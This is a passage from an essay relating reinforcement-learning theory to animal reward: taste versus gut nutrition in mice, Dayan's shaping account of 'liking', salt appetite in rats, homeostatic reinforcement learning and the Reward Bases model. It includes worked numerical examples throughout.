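The signal is now an observation, o, which replaces r in the formula for δ. In a simple case like the corridor, the estimates still settle at the correct long-run totals if o equals the basic value of each step on average, even with a lot of noise. An ideal reasoner could also hold beliefs about what basic value might be and revise them by the rules of probability after each observation, including observations that involve no reward. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories,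 and wants it less before taking a bite.

This proposal handles some of the awkward cases. Another child's eagerness for a disc can be evidence that discs are worth having, so goals acquired by imitation need no separate mechanism. The proposal also allows a person to feel a reward and reject it. A contributor to the online discussion *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* imagines a sadist who feels good when hurting people but doesn't endorse it and avoids doing it. If pleasure is only evidence, the sadist can treat it as misleading.

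The rats that pressed for a cue after the food had made them sick are harder for de Font-Reaulx's proposal to explain. An ideal reasoner would have lowered its estimate of the cue's value as soon as the food made it sick. De Font-Reaulx could answer that an animal may learn by the simple rule above without doing any probability theory, in which case the old value would persist as it does in ordinary temporal-difference learning. But if the proposal holds whether or not animals make careful inferences, behaviour like this can't count for or against it. The proposal seems to be more an interpretation of the reward signal than a rival theory of how animals learn.

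It also leaves open what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. A man might organise his whole life around holiness, and we could fully explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy. This definition avoids a commitment to objective values, but it makes it harder to say when a signal is misleading. An optical illusion about how far away a tree is counts as an error because the tree has an actual distance. If nothing in the world determines how good a doughnut is, it is unclear what the signal gets wrong, and the question of where goals come from returns as the question of what determines basic value.

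The distinction is clearest when an independent standard exists. De Font-Reaulx considers an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 and always produces a signal of 1. The agent's estimate of the doughnut's value will climb to 1, and eating more doughnuts won't correct it because each one produces the same signal.

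## Sweet taste and nutrition: which one is the primary reward

Unlike the agent in the doughnut example, a real animal gets two signals about what it eats. The mouth tastes the food, and some time later the gut detects what was in it. The two signals usually match. Ripe fruit, for example, tastes sweet and contains sugar. They don't match for artificial sweeteners such as sucralose, which taste sweet but supply no energy.

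Sweetness is the textbook example of a primary reward. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, estimates that genes specify about 100 primary rewards and punishers. They include sweet taste, which rewards an animal that is short of energy, and bitter taste, which indicates possible poison. But the taste of sweetness provides no energy itself, and it presumably became rewarding only because sweet foods tended to contain energy. So it is unclear whether the taste or the energy corresponds to r, the reward in reinforcement learning.

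### Licking one fluid and digesting another

To separate taste from nutrition, experimenters implant a thin tube in an animal's stomach. When the animal licks fluid from a spout, a sensor starts a pump that sends a small amount of a different fluid through the tube. A mouse can then taste either sweetener or something bitter while its stomach receives the same sugar.

Tellez, Han and colleagues (2016) used this method to set taste against nutrition in *Separate circuitries encode the hedonic and nutritional values of sugar*. Their mice first chose between a sucralose solution and the same solution with a bitter chemical added, and preferred the one without it. On another day they could lick only the sweet solution, while their stomachs received more sucralose. On a third day they could lick only the bitter mixture, while their stomachs received glucose, a sugar. On the fourth day both drinks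 were available again, and normal mice had shifted strongly towards the bitter one.

The bitter flavour became a secondary reward by predicting glucose in the gut, which psychologists call flavour–nutrient learning. It is less obvious that glucose in the gut is a primary reward. A young mouse drinks milk that is both sweet and nourishing, so signals from its gut could have become rewarding through their association with the sweet taste.

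Experiments with mice that cannot taste sweetness make it unlikely that nutrition gets its reward value from sweet taste. In *Postingestive Modulation of Food Seeking Depends on Vagus-Mediated Dopamine Neuron Activity*, Fernandes, Alves da Silva and colleagues (2020) let such mice press a lever for sucrose (table sugar) or sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. The mice pressed more when each sucrose reward required more presses, but they did not do this for sucralose. The review *Parallels and Overlap* adds that these mice take longer than normal mice to favour sucrose. Singh and colleagues point out that animals have taste preferences from early infancy, so sweetness probably does not get its value from nutrition either. Both sweetness and glucose in the gut therefore seem to be primary rewards.

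However, the gut, like the tongue, responds to certain chemicals that usually accompany nutrition, so its signal is an imperfect measure of how nutritious a food is. According to the review *Dietary sugars*, mice with the same taste defect learned to prefer glucose solutions but not fructose, although the body can use both.

### Sweetness and energy in the striatum

Tellez and colleagues also measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. The ventral part includes the nucleus accumbens, where most of the recordings behind the dispute over prediction errors took place. The dorsal part lies above it. The results were unusually tidy:

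| What the mouse licked | What reached its stomach | Ventral dopamine | Dorsal dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucralose | Sucralose | Rose | Did not rise |
| Sucralose | Glucose | Rose | Rose |
| Sucralose with a bitter chemical | Glucose | Did not rise | Rose |
| Sucralose | L-glucose, a mirror image of glucose that the body cannot use | Rose | Did not rise |

Dopamine in the ventral striatum changed with the taste, while dopamine in the dorsal striatum changed with the energy. Glucose in the stomach had much the same effect on dopamine when the mice were not licking, so the response does not depend on the mice acting to get the sugar.

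The researchers then tested whether the two regions affect what mice drink. They destroyed the neurons that dopamine excites in the dorsal striatum of some mice, and these mice kept choosing the sweet drink on the fourth day of the experiment above. Mice with the same damage in the ventral striatum switched to the bitter drink, as normal mice did. In another experiment, each lick triggered a flash of light that activated these neurons. Activating them in the dorsal striatum completely removed the mice's reluctance to drink the bitter mixture. Activating them in the ventral striatum made the mice lick more of the sweet solution but did not overcome their reluctance to drink the bitter mixture.

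Tellez and colleagues conclude that the striatum prioritizes energy over taste. The division is less strict than it appears in the table because, as they acknowledge, energy alone can also release dopamine in the ventral striatum. In their view, an unpleasant taste can block that release.

### From the gut to the dopamine neurons

These experiments show that mice will drink something unpleasant for its effects in the gut. Fernandes and colleagues asked whether mice would also work for those effects without tasting anything. Hungry, untrained mice hardly pressed a lever that sent sucrose straight to the stomach. The researchers then made the mice thirsty too, and had each press deliver water to drink along with the infusion. Once the mice were pressing reliably, the researchers stopped the water and no longer kept the mice thirsty. The mice that got sucrose kept pressing, and they pressed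 more when each infusion required an average of two or four presses. Mice that got sucralose did not increase their pressing.

Fernandes and colleagues also recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area during infusions. Of 40 neurons followed across two sessions, 18 became more active after sucrose and 8 after sucralose. The signal appears to travel largely along the vagus nerve, which connects the internal organs to the brain. Cutting its hepatic branch, which runs to the area around the liver, eliminated the neurons' stronger response to sucrose than to sucralose. These recordings came from only three mice with the cut and three without, but a lever-pressing experiment with 17 other mice also supports the vagus nerve's role, because the cut greatly reduced pressing for sucrose, although it did not stop it.

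Han, Tellez and colleagues had already shown in *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward* (2018) that activity in the vagus nerve can be rewarding. They used light to activate vagal neurons that serve the gut. Mice repeatedly poked their noses into a hole to get this stimulation and came to prefer flavours and places paired with it.

The two groups disagree about the route. The cell bodies of the vagus nerve's sensory neurons form a cluster on each side of the neck. Han and colleagues found that stimulating the right cluster was rewarding and released dopamine from the substantia nigra, while stimulating the left was not rewarding. Fernandes and colleagues traced the hepatic branch mainly to the left cluster, and stimulating that cluster activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Both results could be correct, because Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether mice would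 work for stimulation on the left. The hepatic branch might also use a different route from the nerves that serve the rest of the gut. Fernandes and colleagues object that the earlier experiment reveals little about nutrients. The objection is fair, because stimulating a nerve can be rewarding even if that nerve does not normally carry signals about sugar.

The vagus is probably not the only route, since cutting it did not stop all of the pressing. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger. Mice without these neurons no longer preferred sucrose to sucralose. Activating the neurons while mice drank sucralose made them prefer it to sucrose. The experiments on dopamine and prediction errors did not identify the source of r, and these pathways are good candidates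 in the case of sugar.

### "Liking" and "wanting"

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues draw a related distinction between "liking" and "wanting". "Liking" is the immediate pleasure of a food, which researchers judge in animals from movements of the face and mouth. It depends on the brain's opioids, and changing dopamine has little effect on it. "Wanting" is the power of a food to attract an animal and make it work to get the food, and it depends on dopamine.

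"Wanting" can occur without much "liking". People with an addiction, for example, may badly "want" a drug that they no longer "like" much. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, connects "liking" mainly with taste and "wanting" with later signals from the gut, and asks why an animal should have both. If only nutrition matters in the end, the pleasure of taste seems unnecessary.

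In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) doubts that the evidence shows wanting and liking to be separate. Animals still make the facial movements when only the brainstem controls their behaviour, so the movements may be reflexes that reveal little about how rewarding the food is. An animal that keeps working for a food it no longer enjoys may have formed a habit. In people, ratings of how pleasant a food is closely predict whether they go on to eat it. Rolls concludes that we normally want things because we like them.

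These objections count against using facial movements to measure pleasure and against reading every persistent habit as "wanting". They matter less to Dayan's question, because the mice in the stomach-tube experiments changed their choices after signals from the gut. Taste and nutrition, whatever one calls them, can therefore lead to different choices.

### Potential-based shaping

Dayan's answer starts from an engineering problem. When a reward comes long after the actions that earned it, a learning program has trouble identifying those actions. Engineers can add rewards along the way, but these often have unintended effects. In one well-known case, a simulated cyclist received extra reward for riding towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, because there was no penalty for riding away.

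Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues proposed in 1999, avoids such effects. The designer gives each state a number, its potential φ (phi), as a hint about how good the state is. The extra reward is the change in potential from one state to the next. If γ is 1, the temporal-difference error becomes

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

The agent now loses exactly as much reward by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it, so riding in a circle gives it no net reward and the best behaviour stays the same.

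Dayan proposes that taste supplies φ and the gut supplies r. A sweet taste raises φ at once, which signals that the animal's last action was probably good. When the gut's signal arrives, φ falls back to zero and the real reward, r, replaces it. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that "wanting" has to repay.

### Three flavours

Dayan simulated three flavours to show what this predicts: one nutritious but not sweet, one sweet but not nutritious, and one moderately sweet and nutritious. In a shorter version, a mouse sees a cup, tastes the drink in it, and later gets a signal from its gut about the drink's nutrition. The potential is zero when the mouse sees the cup, equals the drink's sweetness from the first taste until the gut signal, and then returns to zero. As in the juice example, learned values start at zero and move by half of each error.

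For the matched drink, sweetness and nutrition are both 1. On the first trial, the taste gives an error of 0 + (1 − 0) + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the cup immediately rises to 0.5. The signal from the gut gives an error of 1 + (0 − 1) + 0 − 0 = 0 because the taste correctly predicted the nutrition.

For the empty drink, sweetness is 2 and nutrition is 0. The taste gives an error of 2, and the value of the cup rises to 1. The gut signal then gives an error of 0 + (0 − 2) + 0 − 0 = −2, which lowers the learned value of the taste to −1. On later trials, this negative value reduces the value of the cup.

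The nutritious drink has a sweetness of 0 and a nutrition of 2. Its taste produces no error on the first trial, so the cup gains no value. The signal from the gut then produces an error of 2, which raises the learned value of the taste to 1, and the cup gains value from the second trial on.

| Trials completed | Value of the cup: nutritious, not sweet | Value of the cup: sweet, empty | Value of the cup: matched |
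|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Dayan's simulation uses a slightly lower learning rate and a longer delay before the signal from the gut, but the values change in the same way. The flavour without nutrients has the highest value early on and eventually loses all of it, while the nutritious flavour rises from the lowest value to the highest.

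When the paper appeared, Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared three such flavours. The experiment by Tellez and colleagues comes close, since on the fourth day the mice switched from a sweet drink without nutrients to an unpleasantly bitter but nutritious one. But it compared preferences only before and after training, so it could not show the sweet drink gaining value and then losing it. *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans* describes a more recent experiment in which monkeys learned which pictures led to drinks with different amounts of fat and sugar. The content of the drinks affected what the monkeys learned, but because they swallowed what they tasted, the experiment does not separate the taste signal from the nutrition signal.

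The simulation makes the task easier than it is for a real animal. The potential has to stay high until the signal from the gut arrives, and a taste may not leave a trace that lasts that long. In a further simulation, Dayan let the potential fade steadily during digestion. The value of the food rose quickly, dipped for a while as the fading produced negative errors, and then recovered to the correct level.

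The potential can also change with experience, which is why Dayan calls "liking" editable. An animal that gets sick after eating a food may come to dislike its taste, even if the food did not cause the sickness. Good effects in the gut change "liking" much less and mostly increase "wanting", though researchers originally expected the reverse.

### Does the value of sweetness wash out?

Singh and colleagues reject shaping as a model of built-in rewards. They cite a proof that adding a potential-based shaping reward has the same effect as starting the agent's value function at nonzero values. Experience gradually replaces those starting values, but they argue that built-in rewards such as play remain rewarding for as long as food does. In the Boxes experiment, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have had to last through 10,000 steps without food.

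This argument seems right for play. If opening a box raised the potential, closing it would lower the potential again, and an agent that had learned this would have no reason to keep opening boxes. For taste, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. φ is still 2 every time the mouse tastes the empty drink, but the learned value of the taste has fallen to −2, so the cup ends up with a value of zero. The taste system can therefore produce the same estimate throughout life, and the estimate becomes useful again whenever the animal meets a new sweet food.

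Dayan's proposal complicates the original match, in which the value function comes only from individual learning. If Dayan is right, evolution supplies an initial version of the value function, including values for foods the animal has never eaten. Sweetness would then be a primary reward that does not correspond to r.

Giving animals sweetener for a long time could test this. They should go on preferring sucralose to water indefinitely if sweetness is a lasting reward of its own, but the preference should fade if sweetness is only an estimate. The existing evidence weakly favours a lasting reward. Animals do prefer the sweetener saccharin to water, though their preference for sucrose is much stronger. In the experiment by Tellez and colleagues, sucralose still raised ventral dopamine in mice after five daily sessions in which it had given them no energy, but five sessions may be too few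 for the gut to correct the estimate based on taste. It is also possible that r includes a small permanent reward for sweetness alongside a larger one for nutrition.

Dayan also considers treating the gut's signal itself as shaping. There would then be no true reward, only a potential that estimates something like the animal's life expectancy given the state of its body. Taken literally, this would make r zero everywhere, and every food would eventually lose its value, as a sweet drink without nutrition does. A learner that discounts the future might avoid this, because an improvement in its body now would outweigh the later decline.

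### Nutrients that genes need not specify

Rolls takes nearly the opposite view, that the reward is the taste, smell and texture of food. The evidence is that a single drop of food is a powerful reward, while food placed directly in the stomach produces little reward. The untrained mice that would not press for sucrose delivered to the stomach fit this view. But they would probably have worked for it after a few days of training with water, as other mice did, so a signal that is poor at starting an action can still be good at sustaining one. The signal may be poor at starting an action because it is delayed. By the time it arrives, the animal has done several other things and cannot easily tell that the press caused it. An early estimate from taste would solve this problem.

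Rolls also relies on a delayed signal to explain how animals find nutrients that they cannot taste. An animal that lacks a vitamin may at first have no preference for a food that contains it. If it happens to eat some, its body is in a better state a while later, and it associates the improvement with the food's flavour. The next time, it chooses that food. Rolls concludes that genes can specify a limited number of rewards, such as sweetness, and animals can learn the rest.

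Under Rolls's proposal, an animal needs neither the inborn taste for carrots nor the knowledge of vitamin A that Samuelson and Swinkels compared, as long as it can tell that its body is doing better. Its genes then have to specify much less, but the animal has to try the right food by chance and work out which meal helped, and it may often fail. In experiments Dayan cites, animals that received nutritious and empty pellets less than two minutes apart were poor at working out which pellet had fed them.

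The signal of improvement may also be less general than Rolls suggests. Mice that cannot taste sweetness learned to prefer glucose but not fructose, whereas they should have learned to prefer both if they learned only from a broad sense of being better fed. This suggests that genes specify detectors inside the body for at least some nutrients, as well as taste detectors on the tongue.

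## Salt, hunger and thirst: reward that depends on the body

Rats need sodium to live, but very salty water disgusts them unless they are short of sodium. Laboratory rats almost never are, because their food contains plenty of salt. Experimenters can therefore make a rat short of sodium for the first time and test whether something it has learned to avoid becomes attractive at once or only after new experience.

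### A lever that predicts salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained twelve rats, each with a thin tube leading into its mouth. A metal lever slid out of one wall, accompanied by a sound, and then a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, flowed through the tube. A lever in the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats received the fluids whatever they did.

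Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day the researchers presented the levers again, without any fluid.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats came over and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within a few seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more interested in levers in general. None of the rats had yet tasted salt while in this new bodily state. When the researchers later let salt follow the lever again, the lever did not become more attractive.

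The rats then had free access to salt for five days, which restored their sodium balance. After that they partly avoided the lever again, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

### Why a stored value cannot explain it

Suppose the salt solution is worth −1 to a rat with normal sodium levels and 1 to a rat that is short of sodium. After training, the lever has a learned value of −1. The rat does not see the lever again until the test, so this value cannot change, and the rat should still back away. With the learning rule from the example of the rat working for a light, and a learning rate of 0.1, the rat would need seven trials of seeing the lever and then tasting the salt before the lever's value rose above zero.

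This result is the opposite of the earlier one, in which rats kept working for a cue after the sugar water paired with it had made them sick. The behaviour of those rats fitted an old value that had not been updated. The salt rats must have remembered something other than a value, because the only value they could have remembered was a bad one. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever brought back the taste of salt, and that the brain then revalued this taste based on the body's current state.

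Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such jumps. It adds log κ to the reward the animal has learned to expect, where κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain. If that state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If sodium shortage raises κ to 7.4, the logarithm is 2, and a learned value of −1 becomes 1. But κ has to rise only for the salt lever, since the rats treated the other levers as before, so the formula works only if the animal also remembers what each lever leads to.

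It is less clear which part of the brain does the revaluing. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that builds up in neurons after activity. When rats short of sodium encountered the salt lever, the protein increased most in the nucleus accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently depending on the animal's sodium balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite. The brain may use different circuits for drinking salt water and for approaching a lever that predicts it.

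### When the animal has to learn the change

Bodily need sometimes changes behavior more slowly. Rigoli describes an experiment in which the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed some of the rats until they were full and let all of them press the lever, which no longer produced food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

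The same thing happens in the other direction. According to *Animal emotion*, rats that had learned to press for an unfamiliar food when not hungry did not press more once they were hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports this kind of learning in mice. Balleine calls it incentive learning, and it also applies to thirst. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they worked harder for the sugar water only if they had first drunk some while thirsty.

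Drinking the sugar water was enough to change how hard the rats worked for it. This suggests that they had stored a value for the sugar water, along with the knowledge of which action produced it. The stored value was out of date until they drank the sugar water in their new state.

The online essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* presents the findings on salt and hunger as an apparent contradiction. Burton and Balleine attribute the difference to the kind of behaviour involved. They propose that cues connect directly to the brain's systems for hunger, thirst and other needs, so a change in need immediately changes how strongly a cue attracts the animal. In their account, habits also respond directly to changes in need, but a deliberate action depends on how good its result felt when the animal last consumed it.

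The two experiments also differ in that one created a need for salt and the other removed a need for food. A fairer comparison would keep the need the same. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats newly short of sodium failed to work for salt until they had tasted it again, which supports the distinction between cues and actions. But they also cite a study in which sodium shortage directly increased pressing on a lever that the rats associated with salt. They suggest that this lever was also a cue. They may be right, but a rat also sees any lever it presses, so the distinction is hard to test.

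### Reward as a fall in drive

Neither finding explains why salt or food rewards an animal in one condition and not in another. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose an explanation that makes Hull's drive theory precise. They describe the body's state as a list of levels, such as water, glucose and temperature. Each has a set point, the level at which the body works best. Drive is the distance between the body's state and these set points, and reward is the fall in drive.

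With water as the only variable, and the distance squared, the definitions are

D(H) = (H* − H)²

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's present level of water, H* is the set point, and K is the amount of water in a drink. For a drink of one unit, the reward is:

| Deficit before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
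| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The reward from the same drink is 9 for a very thirsty animal, 1 for a slightly thirsty one, and negative for one that has had enough. The formula also predicts that animals will be cautious. At a deficit of 5, one unit is worth 9 and two units are worth 16, so a certain drink of one unit is better than an even chance of two units or nothing, which is worth 8 on average.

One need can also reduce the reward from meeting another. One version of the drive function adds up the fourth powers of the deficits and takes the square root, which again gives the squared distance when there is only one need. An animal with a water deficit of 2 and no hunger gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3 from one unit of water. If it also has a food deficit of 3, the same drink reduces its drive only from 9.85 to 9.06, a reward of about 0.8. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in this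 way, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have any deficit. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, a cue preceded a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers a rat's temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Warming early moves the body away from its set point, but a learner that adds up reward over the whole day will accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later.

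Digestion is too slow to produce an immediate reward, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates K from taste. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered to the stomach, although both relieved thirst equally well. But taste cannot be the only source of the estimate, because some mice keep working for sugar delivered straight to the stomach.

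### Seeking reward and keeping the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that with this definition of reward, the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward also keeps the body closest to its set point. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. Rearranging the discounted sum of rewards gives

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

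The animal cannot change D₀, so it can increase its total reward only by lowering the discounted sum of its future drives.

For example, suppose an animal has a water deficit of 2 and γ is 0.9. If it drinks one unit at each of the next two steps, its rewards are 3 and 1, and their discounted sum is 3 + 0.9 = 3.9. If it waits one step before drinking, its rewards are 0, 3 and 1, and the sum is 2.7 + 0.81 = 3.51. Waiting lowers the total because the animal stays thirsty for longer.

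The result depends on three conditions. First, the discount factor γ must be below 1. When γ is 1, both animals collect a total reward of 4, and so would an animal that nearly died of thirst before drinking. Second, the estimate of K must be right on average, or the animal will pursue the wrong things. Third, the proof covers only paths that end at the set point. This condition seems less important, because discounting makes any leftover term very small over a long life.

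Keramati and Gutkin use the first condition to explain why animals discount future rewards at all. This seems too strong. If an animal's reward at each step were minus its remaining drive, it would also do best to drink at once, even without discounting. Their result shows that discounting is necessary if reward is a change in drive, but reward could have evolved to depend on the level of drive instead.

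### What "hard-wired" can mean

Singh and colleagues describe primary rewards as hard-wired. This could mean that evolution fixed the rule for calculating reward, including the set points and the shape of the drive function, while the result changes with the body. Given the salt experiment, it cannot mean that evolution gave each object a fixed reward value. When the rats short of sodium finally tasted the salt solution, they made the mouth movements that signal a pleasant taste about forty times as often as on any earlier day, without having to learn to like it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the drive formula to this interaction between taste and sodium need.

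This fits the match between machine and animal reward, because the critic is inside the animal and can respond to sodium levels directly.

Evolution may have fixed less of an animal's response to food and water than of its response to salt. Burton and Balleine cite experiments in which food-deprived rat pups looked for food only if they had eaten while deprived before. Thirsty pups needed the same kind of experience with water. Burton and Balleine think an animal has to learn to connect the taste, smell and look of a food with the need it satisfies. If so, evolution would have fixed the response to nutrients or fluid, and the animal would learn which things supply them. Sodium may need less learning because it has a distinctive taste.

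### One reward number or several

The drive formula explains why salt rewards a rat that is short of it, but not necessarily why the rat approaches the lever. If the rat keeps a single learned value for the lever, that value is still negative at the test, as Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Bases*. Making the value also depend on the state of the body does not help, because the rat has never been short of salt before and so has no estimate for that state.

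Keramati and Gutkin also describe a learner that predicts what each option will deliver and uses its present needs to calculate how much that would reduce its drive. This learner would approach the salt lever at once. But it would also stop pressing for food as soon as it was full, which Balleine's rats did not do.

Millidge and colleagues propose something simpler, in which the animal keeps a separate value function for each need. Each one has its own reward and its own temporal-difference error, and the animal adds up the values according to what it needs now:

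δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

In the salt experiment, r₁ could be the amount of salt that arrives and r₂ the amount of sugar. The weights m₁ and m₂ are the present needs for them, and a weight is negative when the body has too much. Suppose that the weight for sugar is always 1, while the weight for salt is −1 in normal balance and 2 during a shortage. The levers then have these values:

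| Lever | Learned salt value | Learned sugar value | Total in normal balance | Total when short of sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the salt lever's value changes, and it changes before the rat learns anything new. The rat does not need to plan or imagine the taste of salt, as long as it has kept a running estimate of how much salt each lever leads to. Reward Bases also needs little memory. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it stores 108 numbers. An alternative that records how often each square leads to every other square stores 1,296, although it can adapt to any new set of rewards. Reward Bases can adapt only to changes in needs it has tracked from the start, so Millidge and colleagues have to assume that evolution included the need for salt.

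Like the planning learner, this model revalues food faster than Balleine's rats did. Under the model, the weight for food should have dropped once the rats were full, and they should have stopped pressing, but they kept pressing. Reward Bases therefore seems to explain responses to cues better than deliberate actions.

Its weights also don't account for overshooting. With squared distance, K units of water at a deficit of d are worth 2dK − K². A fixed weight for each need keeps only the first term. The difference is slight for small sips, but at a deficit of 5, a drink of 12 units is worth 120 by the first term alone and −24 by the full formula. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing this by offering animals more than they need.

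Standard theory uses one reward number, which would be enough if needs never changed. Millidge and colleagues show that with constant weights their model learns the same total values as ordinary temporal-difference learning. When needs do change, a single number lacks the necessary information, because a reward of −1 doesn't show that it came from salt. An animal may still combine its needs into one number when it chooses. But if it learns about them separately, the original match must include more than one reward signal and more than one value function.

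Millidge and colleagues looked for separate signals in existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which saw cues for different amounts of juice or banana. If all the neurons carried the same error, those that responded strongly to the cue for the most juice should also have responded strongly to the cue for the most banana, but the two responses were not correlated. In seven neurons, the response depended on the type of reward as well as its value. One of these fired less than usual at the cue for the larger portion of banana, which was the monkey's second favourite reward. However, most of the neurons carried a mixture of signals, and Millidge and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because it comes from so few cells in a single animal.

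They simulate a rat experiment that supports the other half of the model, the weighting by present need. Rats ate their fill of one of two rewards and then saw the levers for both. Dopamine rose less for the lever whose reward they had just eaten, even on the first trial.

### Reward as a change in expected lifetime

An animal that is both thirsty and short of salt needs to compare the value of water with that of salt. Dayan suggests that all reward may be change in an inherited estimate of life expectancy, which would provide a common scale. If a drink raised the estimate from 300 days to 310, the increase of 10 would serve as the reward r. Salt would raise the estimate for a rat short of sodium and lower it for a rat with too much. The animal would not have to calculate the estimate, because it could inherit only a mechanism that responds to changes in it.

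As Dayan notes, this is close to homeostatic reinforcement learning. The set point here is the condition in which the animal can expect to live longest.

For the empty sweet drink, changes in a potential cancelled out in the long run. The rearranged sum above shows how discounting can prevent this. Write L for the estimate of expected lifetime, which rises as drive falls. The discounted sum of changes in L is

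−L₀ + (1 − γ)(L₁ + γL₂ + γ²L₃ + …)

The animal therefore does best by keeping L high throughout its life, not just by raising it once. This holds when the reward is L(s′) − L(s). *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) notes that homeostatic reward can be related to potential-based shaping, whose standard form with discounting is γL(s′) − L(s). With that extra γ, the total discounted reward is −L₀ whatever the animal does, so the animal has no reason to prefer water to thirst. Dayan's suggestion can therefore replace ordinary reward only if the brain's version leaves out the extra γ.

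Dayan offers this as speculation, and nobody has found a brain signal that tracks expected lifetime across different needs. Such a signal would be hard to distinguish from a set of separate needs whose weights evolution had adjusted to make animals live longer.

### Rewards without a set point

People and animals often eat more than they need, especially when the food is rich in fat, sugar or salt. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a constant, T, to the reward for very tasty food:

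r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If T is 2 and a bite contains one unit, the bite is worth −1 + 2 = 1 to an animal at its set point. When the animal is one unit over, the next bite is worth 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, so the animal settles one unit above its set point. Overestimating the food's nutrients could not cause this overeating by itself, because an animal at its set point would expect to overshoot by more and find the bite more punishing. The constant T describes overeating without explaining it, and it is a reward that does not depend on need, which the theory was meant to avoid.

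Play is harder to explain, because when every need is at its set point, any change in the body is punishing and nothing is rewarding. A healthy, well-fed monkey should therefore sit still and ignore the puzzle. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not cover novelty or social rewards. Rigoli reviews evidence that very young children seek company and shared attention in every culture studied. Yoshida and colleagues suggest combining homeostatic reward with a separate reward for exploring, which could help an animal find water before it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues' account allows this combination, but the reward is then no longer just a fall in drive.

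Sex does not correct a deficit that threatens the animal's life, and raising young can make the parent's condition worse. Keramati and Gutkin accept that a stable body is itself only a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves. An estimate of expected lifetime has the same limitation, since a longer life does not always leave more descendants. The state of the body can still change what sex is worth to an animal, even though the body has no level of sex to maintain. Burton and Balleine report that after a change in sexual motivation, as after a change in hunger, rats have to experience the reward again before they adjust how hard they work for it.

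## Brain stimulation, drugs and contraception: reward without reproductive success

Sex is rewarding to animals because it produced offspring for their ancestors, but no animal receives a signal of how many offspring it has. The reward comes when an animal mates, and the animal learns from that reward even if no young follow.

Reward can therefore occur without reproductive success in at least three ways. An electric current or a drug can act directly on the brain's reward and learning circuits, bypassing the critic. A substitute can trigger the critic, as when a male beetle courts a beer bottle. Or the critic can respond to what it evolved to detect while something, such as contraception, prevents the usual result. All three seem to be evidence against the idea that primary rewards are hard-wired for reproductive success, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the idea claims.

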